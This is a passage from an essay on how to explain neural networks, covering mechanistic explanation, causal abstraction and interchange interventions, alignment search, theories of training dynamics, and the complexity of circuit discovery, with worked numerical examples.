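Nanda and colleagues found evidence for each stage. They broke the embeddings down into waves of different frequencies, much as a sound can be broken down into tones. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies contributed appreciably, and later stages made significant use of five. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity. The weights from the hidden units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

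They also intervened by removing frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five made the network perform worse, while removing all the others did no harm. Together these results are much stronger evidence than either alone, because the first shows that the five frequencies matter and the second shows that the explanation has not left out anything the network needs at that stage.

The explanation is weakest at the multiplication step. Attention heads can multiply in a limited way, but a ReLU unit cannot multiply its inputs. Nanda and colleagues showed that the hidden units' activations closely fit the required products, but a close fit does not show step by step how the weights produce them. In the new mechanists' terms, they identified what an activity has to accomplish and showed that it does so, without fully explaining how.

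### The same task by another route

Networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from other random starting weights used the same algorithm with different frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that transformers can also add on a clock with a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. Similar networks learned it when the researchers replaced the learned attention with constant attention, so that the heads simply added the two embeddings together.

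An ordinary clock face shows the idea. Take two hours and find the point halfway between them. For 1 and 3, it lies in the direction of 2. For 12 and 4, which also add up to 4 on a clock, it lies in the direction of 2 again, but nearer the centre. For 6 and 10, it lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. All pairs that add up to 4 have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so a network can find the sum by working out which line the point is on, without multiplying cosines. The method fails for 5 and 11, whose halfway point is the centre itself and lies on every line. In the formula for the score, this appears as an extra factor:

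|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is at or near zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

Both algorithms arrange the numbers in circles and give high scores to the right answer, so a researcher who looked only at the embeddings, or only at the accuracy, could not tell them apart. Only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between the two inputs, and Zhong and colleagues used this to classify networks. They also varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched quite sharply from one algorithm to the other, and that some networks ran several imperfect versions in parallel.

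Williams and colleagues argue that behaviour is still evidence about mechanisms if researchers look at patterns of error and confidence as well as the success rate. The Pizza supports this argument and also limits what anyone can infer from explaining a single network. However, Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, while the components that carried it out changed.

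### When removing a part misleads

Nanda and colleagues could check their ablations against a formula. Researchers studying larger models often have little other evidence, and ablations can make a part seem more or less important than it is.

Disabling a part of a network can make that part look less important than it is. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled all of these heads at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little took over the copying. From that result alone, someone might have concluded that the original heads hardly mattered.

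Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that such compensation is common on ordinary text too. It is usually partial, varies a great deal from one input to another, and sometimes overshoots. Some of it involves no backup part, because a transformer rescales its final activity to a standard size before scoring words. Suppose the activity has a strength of 4 in the direction of the right word and 3 in an unrelated direction. Its size is 5, so the score after rescaling is 4/5 = 0.8. Removing a head that supplied 2 of the 4 also reduces the size to about 3.6, so the score falls to about 0.55, rather than to the 2/5 = 0.4 it would be if the size had stayed at 5. Rushing and Nanda reported that this rescaling can restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

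A part can also look more important than it is. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced a region in the brains of zebra finches, and the birds' songs immediately deteriorated. But when the region was permanently destroyed, birds recovered their songs within days. Sudden silencing had disrupted a second region, which controls the song and normally receives input from the first. After permanent damage, the second region's activity returned to normal, and so did the song. Ablating a unit in a neural network carries the same risk, because setting the unit to an unusual value can push later layers into states they never enter in normal use. Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching depend on how researchers corrupt the activity and how they measure the effect.

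Even when an ablation correctly identifies which parts are necessary, it can suggest the wrong role for them. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. The chip's designers knew exactly how it worked, so the results could be checked. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulated chip and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. For 1,565 of them, removal made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected one or two games, and some were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*.

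Each of these transistors contributes to some small operation, such as part of an addition, that one game needs at a crucial moment and another does not, so it would be wrong to call them Donkey Kong transistors. Recording activity was no more helpful. Some transistors tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although none had the function of representing brightness. Part of the problem was the choice of phenomenon, since the chip has no special mechanism for any one game. If Jonas and Kording had asked how it adds two numbers, the same removals might have been more informative. The study shows that a complete set of single ablations, each carried out perfectly, can leave the mechanism unknown. It doesn't show that ablations of networks are useless, since a trained network may contain more specialised parts than a general-purpose chip.

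### What the explanation has to include

The central requirement, stated by David Kaplan and Craver in 2011, is that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. A formula that only predicts a network's outputs from its inputs does not meet this requirement, however accurate it is.

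On this account, an explanation of a neural network has to begin with a definite phenomenon, including the range of inputs and any characteristic errors. It has to identify the parts that contribute, which may be directions or groups of units, and the operation each performs. It also has to connect these operations from input to output without unexplained steps, and leave out whatever makes no difference. A complete list of the weights does not meet this last requirement. The new mechanists do not hold that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose, and a simplified model can still convey how a mechanism works.

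The explanation of modular addition meets most of these demands, except for the multiplication. The explanations of induction heads and CLIP's two-way units meet fewer. An algorithm alone, such as "turn the numbers into angles and add the angles", does not yet qualify, because it doesn't show which parts of the network carry out each step. Causal abstraction is an attempt to define precisely what it takes to show this.

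## Explanation by the algorithm a network implements

On a rival view, we have explained a network once we have found a simpler algorithm that it implements, and we name and study its parts only to check that it does. A network contains no lines of code, so anyone who holds this view has to say what it takes for numbers passing through weighted connections to implement an algorithm.

### From Marr's levels to Chalmers's parts

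In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The top level is what the system computes and why, the middle level is the steps and representations it uses, and the bottom level is the physical parts that carry out the steps. For the hand-built pair network, the top level is the task of judging whether two pairs are related in the same way, the middle level is an algorithm with three comparisons, and the bottom level is thirteen units and their weights.

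*Causal Abstraction* places mechanistic interpretability at the middle level. Researchers can already read a network's weights, but they lack an account of its steps that a person can follow. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that early language model researchers occasionally used "mechanisms" in a similar way, to mean the algorithm inside a model.

Marr's levels don't include a test for whether a system implements a given algorithm. In 1967 Hilary Putnam suggested that a system implements an algorithm if we can map its states onto the algorithm's states so that they follow one another in the right order. Putnam and John Searle later argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an algorithm's state has several components, such as the cells of a Turing machine's tape. On his account, each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the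 parts must affect one another as the components do. Geiger and colleagues broadly accept this answer and use causal abstraction to define when the causal relations among the parts match those among the components.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule that works out each variable's value from the values of others. The algorithm for the pair task has four inputs, x1 to x4, and three further variables:

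M1 = 1 if x1 = x2, otherwise 0

M2 = 1 if x3 = x4, otherwise 0

V = 1 if M1 = M2, otherwise 0

V is the verdict, and V = 1 means "same relation". The network is also a causal model, with thirteen variables whose rules are the weighted sums and ReLU.

An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. On the input 0, 1, 1, 0, neither pair matches, so M1 and M2 are 0 and V is 1. If we fix M1 at 1, M2 stays at 0 and V changes to 0, although the first two items still differ. An interchange intervention fixes the variable at the value it has on another input.

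### The pair network implements the algorithm

To compare the network with the algorithm, we assign each variable of the algorithm its own group of units. Each unit belongs to one group or to none. We then specify how each group's activity translates into a value of its variable. The groups and the translations together make up the alignment map.

The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening and translating can happen in either order. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and we must end up with the same values. If τ is the alignment map, i is an intervention on the network and i* is its translation, then for every i that the map can translate:

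τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under i*

When the inputs are 0s and 1s, this alignment map works for the pair network:

| Variable | Units | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to x4 | the four input units | same value |
| M1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| M2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| V | the output unit | 1 if it is zero, 0 if it is above zero |

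The second hidden layer, k1 to k4, has no counterpart in the algorithm.

The proof has three steps. First, h1 and h2 are both 0 when the first two items match, and exactly one of them is 1 when they differ, so they always translate into the right value of M1. The same holds for h3, h4 and M2. Second, changing h1 and h2 does not affect h3 and h4, just as fixing M1 does not affect M2. Third, the output depends only on a = h1 + h2 and b = h3 + h4, each of which is 0 or 1. The sum at the output unit is 0 if both are 0, −1.98 if both are 1, and 0.01 if they differ, so the output is zero exactly when M1 = M2, which is the algorithm's rule for V. These cases cover every input and every state that an interchange intervention could copy from one run to another.

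Here is one such intervention, which copies the state for the first pair from a source input into a run on a base input.

| Run | Network: h1, h2, h3, h4 | Network: output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | M1 = 0, M2 = 0, V = 1 |
| Source input 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | M1 = 1, M2 = 1, V = 1 |
| Base input after the copy | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | M1 = 1, M2 = 0, V = 0 |

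The verdict is "same relation" on both inputs, but after the copy it is "different relations" in the network and in the algorithm.

The definition covers only states that some input can produce. No input sets h1 and h2 both to 1, so the alignment map does not translate that state. If we force both units to 1 anyway, the table would translate them as a match because they are equal, but a is then 2. If the second pair matches, the output is 0.02 and the verdict is "different relations", where the algorithm gives "same relation". An ablation that pushes units to unusual values may therefore give a different result from the algorithm, even if the network implements it.

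### Where the match ends

Suppose that both pairs differ and that a is larger than b. The sum at the output unit is then

(a − b) − 0.99(a + b) = 0.01a − 1.99b

which is above zero when a is more than 199 times b. For whole numbers from 0 to 199 this never happens, because no distance exceeds 199 and no mismatch is smaller than 1, so the proof still works. If we also allow the number 200, the input 200, 0, 1, 0 gives 0.01 and the wrong verdict. The claim that the network implements the algorithm is therefore true for one range of inputs and false for another.

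A network can answer correctly throughout the range and still compute the answer differently from the algorithm. Suppose the only inputs are 200, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0. In each, one pair matches and the other doesn't, and the network correctly answers "different relations". If we copy h1 and h2 from the first run into the second, the distances are 200 and 1, and the network still answers "different relations". After the corresponding change, the algorithm has two mismatches and answers "same relation".

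For larger networks, nobody can derive the range from the weights. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, search for it by experiment. They take inputs that a network answers correctly and link two of them if copying a state between them, in either direction, gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They then look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.

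The researchers tried this on a small language model that they had trained to evaluate a formula of the form "(A and B) or C". They deliberately started from an incomplete algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. One place in the model seemed to hold that answer, but only about 78% of interventions there had the predicted effect. In the group of inputs where the interventions worked, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was the same as C. The place held only C. By repeating the search on "A and B", the researchers recovered the full formula and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer.

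Narrowing the range can also make a match too easy. Li and colleagues looked for a model's representation of the language that people speak in a city. The proposed match succeeded only 14.3% of the time over all the cities, but about 98% of the time within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups. But copying the language of one English-speaking city into another should change nothing, so success within such a group is weak evidence that the model represents language there.

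### Approximate algorithms

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does under the matching intervention.

In the pair network with binary inputs, h1 and h2 score 100% as the match for M1, while unit k3 scores 62.5%. For half of all pairs of inputs, copying k3 leaves its value unchanged and the answer stays correct. For the other half, the new answer fits the change in one case out of four, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. A score well above half can therefore come mostly from interventions that change nothing.

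The score also depends on which inputs we test. If we pick the four inputs at random from the whole numbers 0 to 999, h1 and h2 score about 99.5%. But two numbers picked this way almost never match, so a rule that always outputs "same relation" would agree with the network 99.3% of the time after the same interventions. In 2019, Sander Beckers and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, which judges an abstraction by its largest mismatch instead of its average. On that measure, the input 200, 0, 1, 0 alone counts against the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* leaves the choice of measure open, because a safety researcher may need a perfect match on some inputs and not on others.

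An approximate algorithm can be a better explanation than an exact one. The pair network has a short exact algorithm: work out the two distances, and answer "different relations" if one is more than 199 times the other. This also covers the cases in which one pair matches, since any positive number is more than 199 times zero. The algorithm predicts every verdict, including the wrong ones, so it is the one to use for repairing the network. But the number 199 doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network has in common with a chimpanzee that succeeds at the task. Similarly, we say that a pocket calculator adds, even though it gives no correct answer when the sum is too long for its display. Exactness is also easy to achieve. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an exact interpretation of itself, though not a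 useful one.

The choice of algorithm affects what counts as an error. The network's answer to 201, 1, 3, 2 is wrong for the task, but every step is correct under the exact algorithm, because 200 is more than 199 times 1. The network's final comparison counts as a fault only under the approximate algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that an intermediate state can misrepresent something only if we give priority to an algorithm that fits the network less well than another would. They suggest we might do so because simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better in new cases, and because some systems treat a wrong answer as an error and correct themselves. A network corrects itself this way only during training, when wrong answers lead to changes in its weights. After training, whether a state counts as an error would depend largely on which algorithm we find more useful. That is awkward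 for philosophers who regard misrepresentation as a fact about the system.

### Finding the algorithm in a trained network

Geiger and colleagues chose the pair network's weights to suit the algorithm, so each variable has its own units. Training gives no such guarantee. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates the problem with a small network that should answer "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1. Its two hidden units are

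u1 = 0.94p − 0.34q, u2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if u1 + u2 − 1.8 is above zero. This is the plane of p and q, turned by 20 degrees.

Suppose that p is 0 and q is 1, and we replace p with its value from a run in which both are 1. The algorithm "p and q" then gives "true". If we copy u1 from that run, the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". If we first turn the axes back by 20 degrees, the coordinates are p and q themselves. Copying the first coordinate and undoing the turn gives u1 = 0.60 and u2 = 1.28, so the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is "true". The network implements the algorithm, but the vehicle for p is a direction in activation space, not a unit.

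Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. A program runs the network on two inputs, rotates the layer's activity, copies the dimensions assigned to a variable from one run to the other, reverses the rotation and completes the run. It compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the difference.

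The researchers applied the method to a network that had learned the pair task perfectly. Each item was a random list of numbers, and the network also succeeded on items it had never seen. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for matching M1 and M2 to each of the network's three layers. The rotation results are for a version of the network with 16 units per layer.

| Matching method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
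|---|---|---|---|
| Best rotation | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Best groups of units found by search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Groups of units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the first layer, the rotation matched the algorithm perfectly and no block of neighbouring units came close, though the search did not test other groupings of units. By the third layer nothing did better than guessing, as one would expect if the network had already combined the two comparisons. The scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

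The researchers also tested a rival algorithm that stores the first item and does all the comparing at the end. It never scored above 0.55. When they tried to split the representation of M1 into parts that identified the items, they again did no better than guessing. The network seems to keep the fact that two items match and discard which items they were.

This second check matters because a perfect score can mislead. In the same paper, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The search found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But this part of the activity could be split into two representations, one for each word, with scores of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words there, and later layers could work out whether the first implied the second.

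A flexible search can also find structure that training did not create. On untrained networks that performed at chance on the pair task, the search failed when the hidden layers were small, but its scores rose when they were far larger than the input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) repeated the experiment on trained networks with more powerful, nonlinear alignment maps, and the difference between the layers disappeared. They also proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

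Even linear maps can make an incorrect algorithm appear correct. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model in which one direction separates "man" from "woman" and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A map that combines the two directions can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb, even though the model never uses gender to choose it. They found such combinations in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. A perfect score is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that an algorithm is correct.

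Distributed alignment search needs someone to propose the algorithm first. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used it to test how the language model Llama reasons about things that come in cycles, and concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition. The small network that added on a circle worked differently, so the most natural guess about how a network does a task may be wrong. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to remove the need for a guess. It proves that an existing procedure for discovering causes can recover an abstraction from the system itself if many low-level variables do similar work. Its tests so far cover simulations and a network that does arithmetic.

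### How intermediate states get their content

Suppose we already know what the pair network's inputs and output stand for, such as four shapes and a verdict. In the algorithm, M2 is 1 exactly when the last two shapes match, and the verdict depends on M2. Geiger and colleagues argue that this role makes M2 represent the match, and that it satisfies Harding's criteria. Units h3 and h4 play the same role in the network, so they represent the match too. In the trained network, directions or regions of activation space get their content in this way. The argument does not explain how the inputs and the output come to stand for anything.

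Inheritance becomes strange when the alignment map is complicated. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two inner parts. D1 checks whether the first two items match, but no other part uses it. D2 computes the whole verdict from the four items in one step, and the output copies D2. An alignment map can still recover M2 from this circuit, because D1 and D2 have the same value exactly when the last two items match. But setting M1 to 0 requires fixing D1 at 0 and rewriting D2 to check whether the last two items differ. This operation on the circuit, rather than any state of the circuit, would then carry the content of M1.

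Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they agree that the algorithm would explain the circuit badly. They compare the circuit with a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child really uses the three comparisons and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows, because only the inputs to M2 have changed. If the child fails, the state we matched to M2 represented at most sameness among faces. We have no reason to expect success with arrows from a circuit that computes the verdict in one step.

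### The interventionist argument

The case for explaining networks by algorithms draws on James Woodward's account of causal explanation. On this account, we explain an outcome by identifying what made a difference to it, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different and, in principle, control the result. Causal abstraction guarantees that we can do this for any change to the algorithm's variables. For example, we can find out what the pair network would have answered if the first two items had matched by setting M1 to 1 in the algorithm.

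We can also answer the same question, and many others, from the weights, but a detailed answer can identify the wrong difference as the cause. *Causal Abstraction* uses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. On the input 3, 1, 2, 6, unit h1 is 2 and the pair network outputs "same relation". Raising h1 to 5 would not change the output, but making the first pair match would. So "the first pair differs" describes the cause at the right level of detail, while "h1 is 2" is too specific.

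This argument supports the algorithm as an explanation only under the conditions where researchers have established the match. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. If changing an internal state makes a model refuse a request, researchers can conclude that intervening on that state changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold under a new kind of attack.

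Geiger and colleagues reply that a well-chosen algorithm can help predict how a network behaves under new conditions. They cite a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how well models would do on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that could judge whether a price lay between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira. The predictions worked in cases where other methods failed, because a model tended to succeed when it fitted the new input into the algorithm it already used. Whether a network will do this depends on how it acquired the algorithm, so Geiger and colleagues hold that predicting unfamiliar behaviour also requires understanding how the network learns.

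## Explanation by training, design and objective

If predicting a network's behaviour requires knowing how it learned, it may be better to explain the learning process than the trained network. On this view, a good explanation describes the network's architecture, its training data, the objective that training pursued and the rule for changing the weights. Engineers choose all of these but, as Barez and colleagues point out, they don't choose what the network learns.

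### Is a network that works a theory?

In the late 1980s psychologists trained networks to reproduce human abilities such as reading aloud, and offered the networks as accounts of how people do these things. Michael McCloskey objected in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that such a network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, although it might help someone develop a theory. If nobody can tell which of the network's properties enable it to read aloud, then training it hasn't explained how it reads or how people do.

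Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, illustrates the worry with a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict correctly which uprisings become revolutions. This success does not show that revolutions involve 72 of anything, and the historian cannot say what else it shows. We can predict which sentences will go wrong if we delete a rule from a symbolic grammar, but Green suspects that if we asked what justifies unit 123 of a network, the answer would be "No reason in particular".

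Mark Seidenberg replied to McCloskey in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). As Goldsmith summarises the reply in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998), a descriptive theory organises the findings about one task, while an explanatory theory derives them from facts about the task and a few principles that we have other reasons to accept. For a connectionist, these principles concern how networks learn and represent things in general, so no single unit needs its own justification.

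People read common words aloud faster than rare ones, and they read "mint" more easily than "pint", because "hint" and "print" sound like "mint". In the network that Seidenberg and James McClelland built in 1989, both effects result from how training adjusts the weights. Practising a word improves the network's reading of that word, and practising "hint" also improves its reading of "mint", because it uses some of the same weights for both. The same adjustments make its reading of "pint" worse, so it needs more practice on "pint" to compensate. This explanation does not refer to any hidden unit, and it should apply to any network that learns English spelling in a similar way.

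Goldsmith's other example is deep dyslexia, in which brain damage leads people to misread words as others that look similar or have related meanings. In 1993, David Plaut and Tim Shallice tried to reproduce these errors by damaging neural networks. They varied the architecture, the training procedure and the definition of the task, but the pattern of errors hardly changed. All the networks had learned stable patterns of activity for word meanings, towards which nearby patterns drifted. Damage could shift the activity for one word close enough to another word's stable pattern that it drifted there instead.

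This is a good answer to the question about unit 123, since a property that survives so many changes can't depend on one unit. But Plaut and Shallice found the stable patterns by examining trained networks. Seidenberg's approach avoids having to explain every network separately, but researchers still have to find out what the networks have in common.

*The New Associationism* (2026) takes a similar approach to current AI, looking for lessons about human minds in the general structure of learning without assuming that brains contain anything like a transformer.

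### A short recipe for an unreadable network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a more radical reason to focus on training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to them. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that for many tasks no description shorter than the weights exists.

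Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out much that would improve play, and centuries of instruction books have not changed this. Networks that recognise objects seem to be more like Go. When they wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand the shrunken versions either.

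Lillicrap and Kording's reason is that the world is full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network has to store such facts to use them. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but brain cells are not. A simplified description of a brain might still predict eye movements, for example, but they doubt that it could do what the brain does in a complicated environment.

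But the recipe is short only if we leave out the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether we must include all of ImageNet in our account of vision. The photographs take up roughly 140 gigabytes, while the 60 million weights of AlexNet, a network trained on them, take up about a quarter of a gigabyte. The full recipe is therefore several hundred times longer than the list of weights it was supposed to improve on.

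Lillicrap and Kording accept that the data can't be summarised, and treat them separately from the principles. Engineers need the principles to build a better network, but the principles don't explain why the network calls a particular photograph a cat, because the same code would have produced a mushroom classifier if it had been given photographs of mushrooms.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from similar premises. A network that succeeds on new examples must have picked up regularities in the old ones, and regularities make data compressible. A good explanation should therefore expose the structure the network has learned. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 uses five frequencies instead of a table with 12,769 entries. Lillicrap and Kording could accept that case, because they expect short descriptions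 where the task is simple. A language model probably has some parts that can be described briefly and some that can't. There may be a short description of how it keeps track of who lives where, for instance, even if there is none of what it knows about balloons.

They also proposed testing whether a language for describing trained networks is useful by seeing if people could use it to write a network directly, without training. The curve detectors that Nick Cammarata and colleagues built by hand in 2021 pass this test for one small part of an image classifier. Nobody has done the same for a whole network that recognises objects.

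### A theory of how networks learn

Someone can know a network's training code without understanding what it does. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Like the physics of gases, it would mostly predict averages and totals rather than individual weights. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, and laws that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data.

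One of their results concerns the size of the steps that training takes. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss, a number that measures the network's error. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight w and equals ½sw², where s is the sharpness, or how strongly the loss curves. The slope at w is sw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If s is below 2/η, w approaches the minimum at zero; otherwise, if s is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A sharpness of 15 multiplies w by −0.5 at each step, and a sharpness of 25 multiplies it by −1.5.

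In a network with many weights, the sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks of three designs, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed near that value. According to the simple formula, training should be about to fail at that point, but the loss kept falling.

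A network with two weights shows how training can recover when the sharpness exceeds the limit. Its output is uvx and the correct output is x, so the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the task, and the sharpness at each of these solutions is u² + v². If training starts at u = 5 and v = 0.22 with learning rate η = 0.1, the product is 1.1 and the sharpness is about 25, which is above the limit. Over the next three steps the product goes to 0.85, 1.23 and 0.66, and it later reaches −3.1. These large swings also shrink u. After 20 steps the product is almost exactly 1 and the sharpness has fallen to about 12.8, where training is stable.

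Alex Damian and colleagues worked out in 2022 how such oscillations push larger networks back towards the limit. It is less clear why the sharpness rises. Researchers have proved that it rises in networks without nonlinear functions, but Simon and colleagues list the general case as an open problem.

The learning rate helps to explain why training produces one network and not another that behaves identically. We can rescale the two-weight network, like the pair network, without changing any output. Going from u = 1 and v = 1 to u = 10 and v = 0.1 raises the sharpness from 2 to 100.01, and training can't settle at the second pair of weights unless the learning rate is below about 0.02. The learning rate doesn't explain what either network represents, since the same limit applies to networks that classify photographs and networks that add.

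Other results are more directly about what a network learns. Under idealised conditions, a deep network without nonlinear functions first learns the strongest pattern linking its inputs to its outputs, then the next strongest, and researchers can calculate when it will learn each one. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and think that each needs the other. Interpretability researchers assume that contents correspond to directions, that only a few are active at once, and that a small set of components produces each behaviour. A theory of learning could show when training makes these assumptions true. It could also explain why a mechanism develops, as evolution does for the parts of an organism. Interpretability gives theorists specific findings to explain.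 For example, the discovery that networks use waves to do modular addition has already led to mathematical work on why training produces that solution.

Supporters of learning mechanics concede that it is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. It also can't yet predict from a dataset how quickly a model's error will fall as the model grows. Its supporters have not agreed on how to define features, the things a network learns. The theory explains a good deal about training, but so far it explains little about any specific thing a trained model does.

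### Is full reverse engineering feasible?

Lillicrap and Kording suggested that researchers might look for a proof that some trained networks are impossible to understand. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, proves narrower results about how long it takes to find circuits that meet various definitions, in layered networks like the pair network.

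One such problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit, no larger than a given size, that by itself produces the network's output for one input. For example, the pair network's verdict for the input 3, 3, 2, 6 is "different relations". The network has eight hidden units, and we can switch off any combination of them, so there are 256 possible circuits. The smallest that still gives that verdict consists of h4 and k2. With 300 hidden units, there would be about 2 × 10^90 circuits to check.

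Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. On the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no method can solve it quickly for every network. Requiring the circuit to work for all inputs makes the problem harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. Many of the problems they studied remain hard when certain features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

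They also found easier problems. One is to find a working circuit with at least one indispensable unit, which can be done quickly. We remove units in any order until the verdict changes. The circuit we had just before the last removal works, and the last unit we removed is indispensable to it. In the example, we could remove every hidden unit except h4 and k2, and removing either of those would then change the verdict. In a larger network, the circuit found this way may still contain many units that do nothing.

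A proof of this kind concerns the worst case. It shows that no quick method works on every network, but the failures may be limited to networks that someone constructed to encode a difficult puzzle. Training produces only a small fraction of the possible networks, and nobody has shown that the hard cases are among them. Checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied is also NP-hard, yet programs routinely solve industrial examples with huge numbers of variables. Trained networks may still be hard, but the theorem alone can't show that they are.

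Finding the smallest circuit might also be the wrong goal. The circuit of h4 and k2 explains the verdict on one input, but it omits k4, which the network needs to handle many pairs that both differ. A larger circuit that works across the whole task would be a better explanation. The theorem therefore limits only one precise version of reverse engineering.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader, less formal objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that complex systems are generally hard to explain from the smallest parts upwards. They recommend starting with patterns across whole layers that correspond to things like honesty, and using them to monitor and control the model.

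Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist in this way. They argue that a mechanism's parts can be large and spread out, and that a lower level of description is not automatically better. A pattern across a layer can then be part of a mechanism, which counts against the claim that interpretability must start from single units. The worry about length remains, because even a description in terms of large parts could run to millions of entries.

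A partial explanation may be enough for some purposes. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* discusses an argument by Emily Sullivan, who imagines a climate model that has to compute factorials. There are several ways to program a factorial, but a climate scientist needs to know only that the program computes it correctly. Someone repairing an image classifier may similarly be able to ignore how one layer detects edges. But this works only if the ignored part reliably does what the explanation assumes. Psychologists who use a network to study reading can't ignore how it reads, because that is what they want to know.

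### Can one recipe produce different algorithms?

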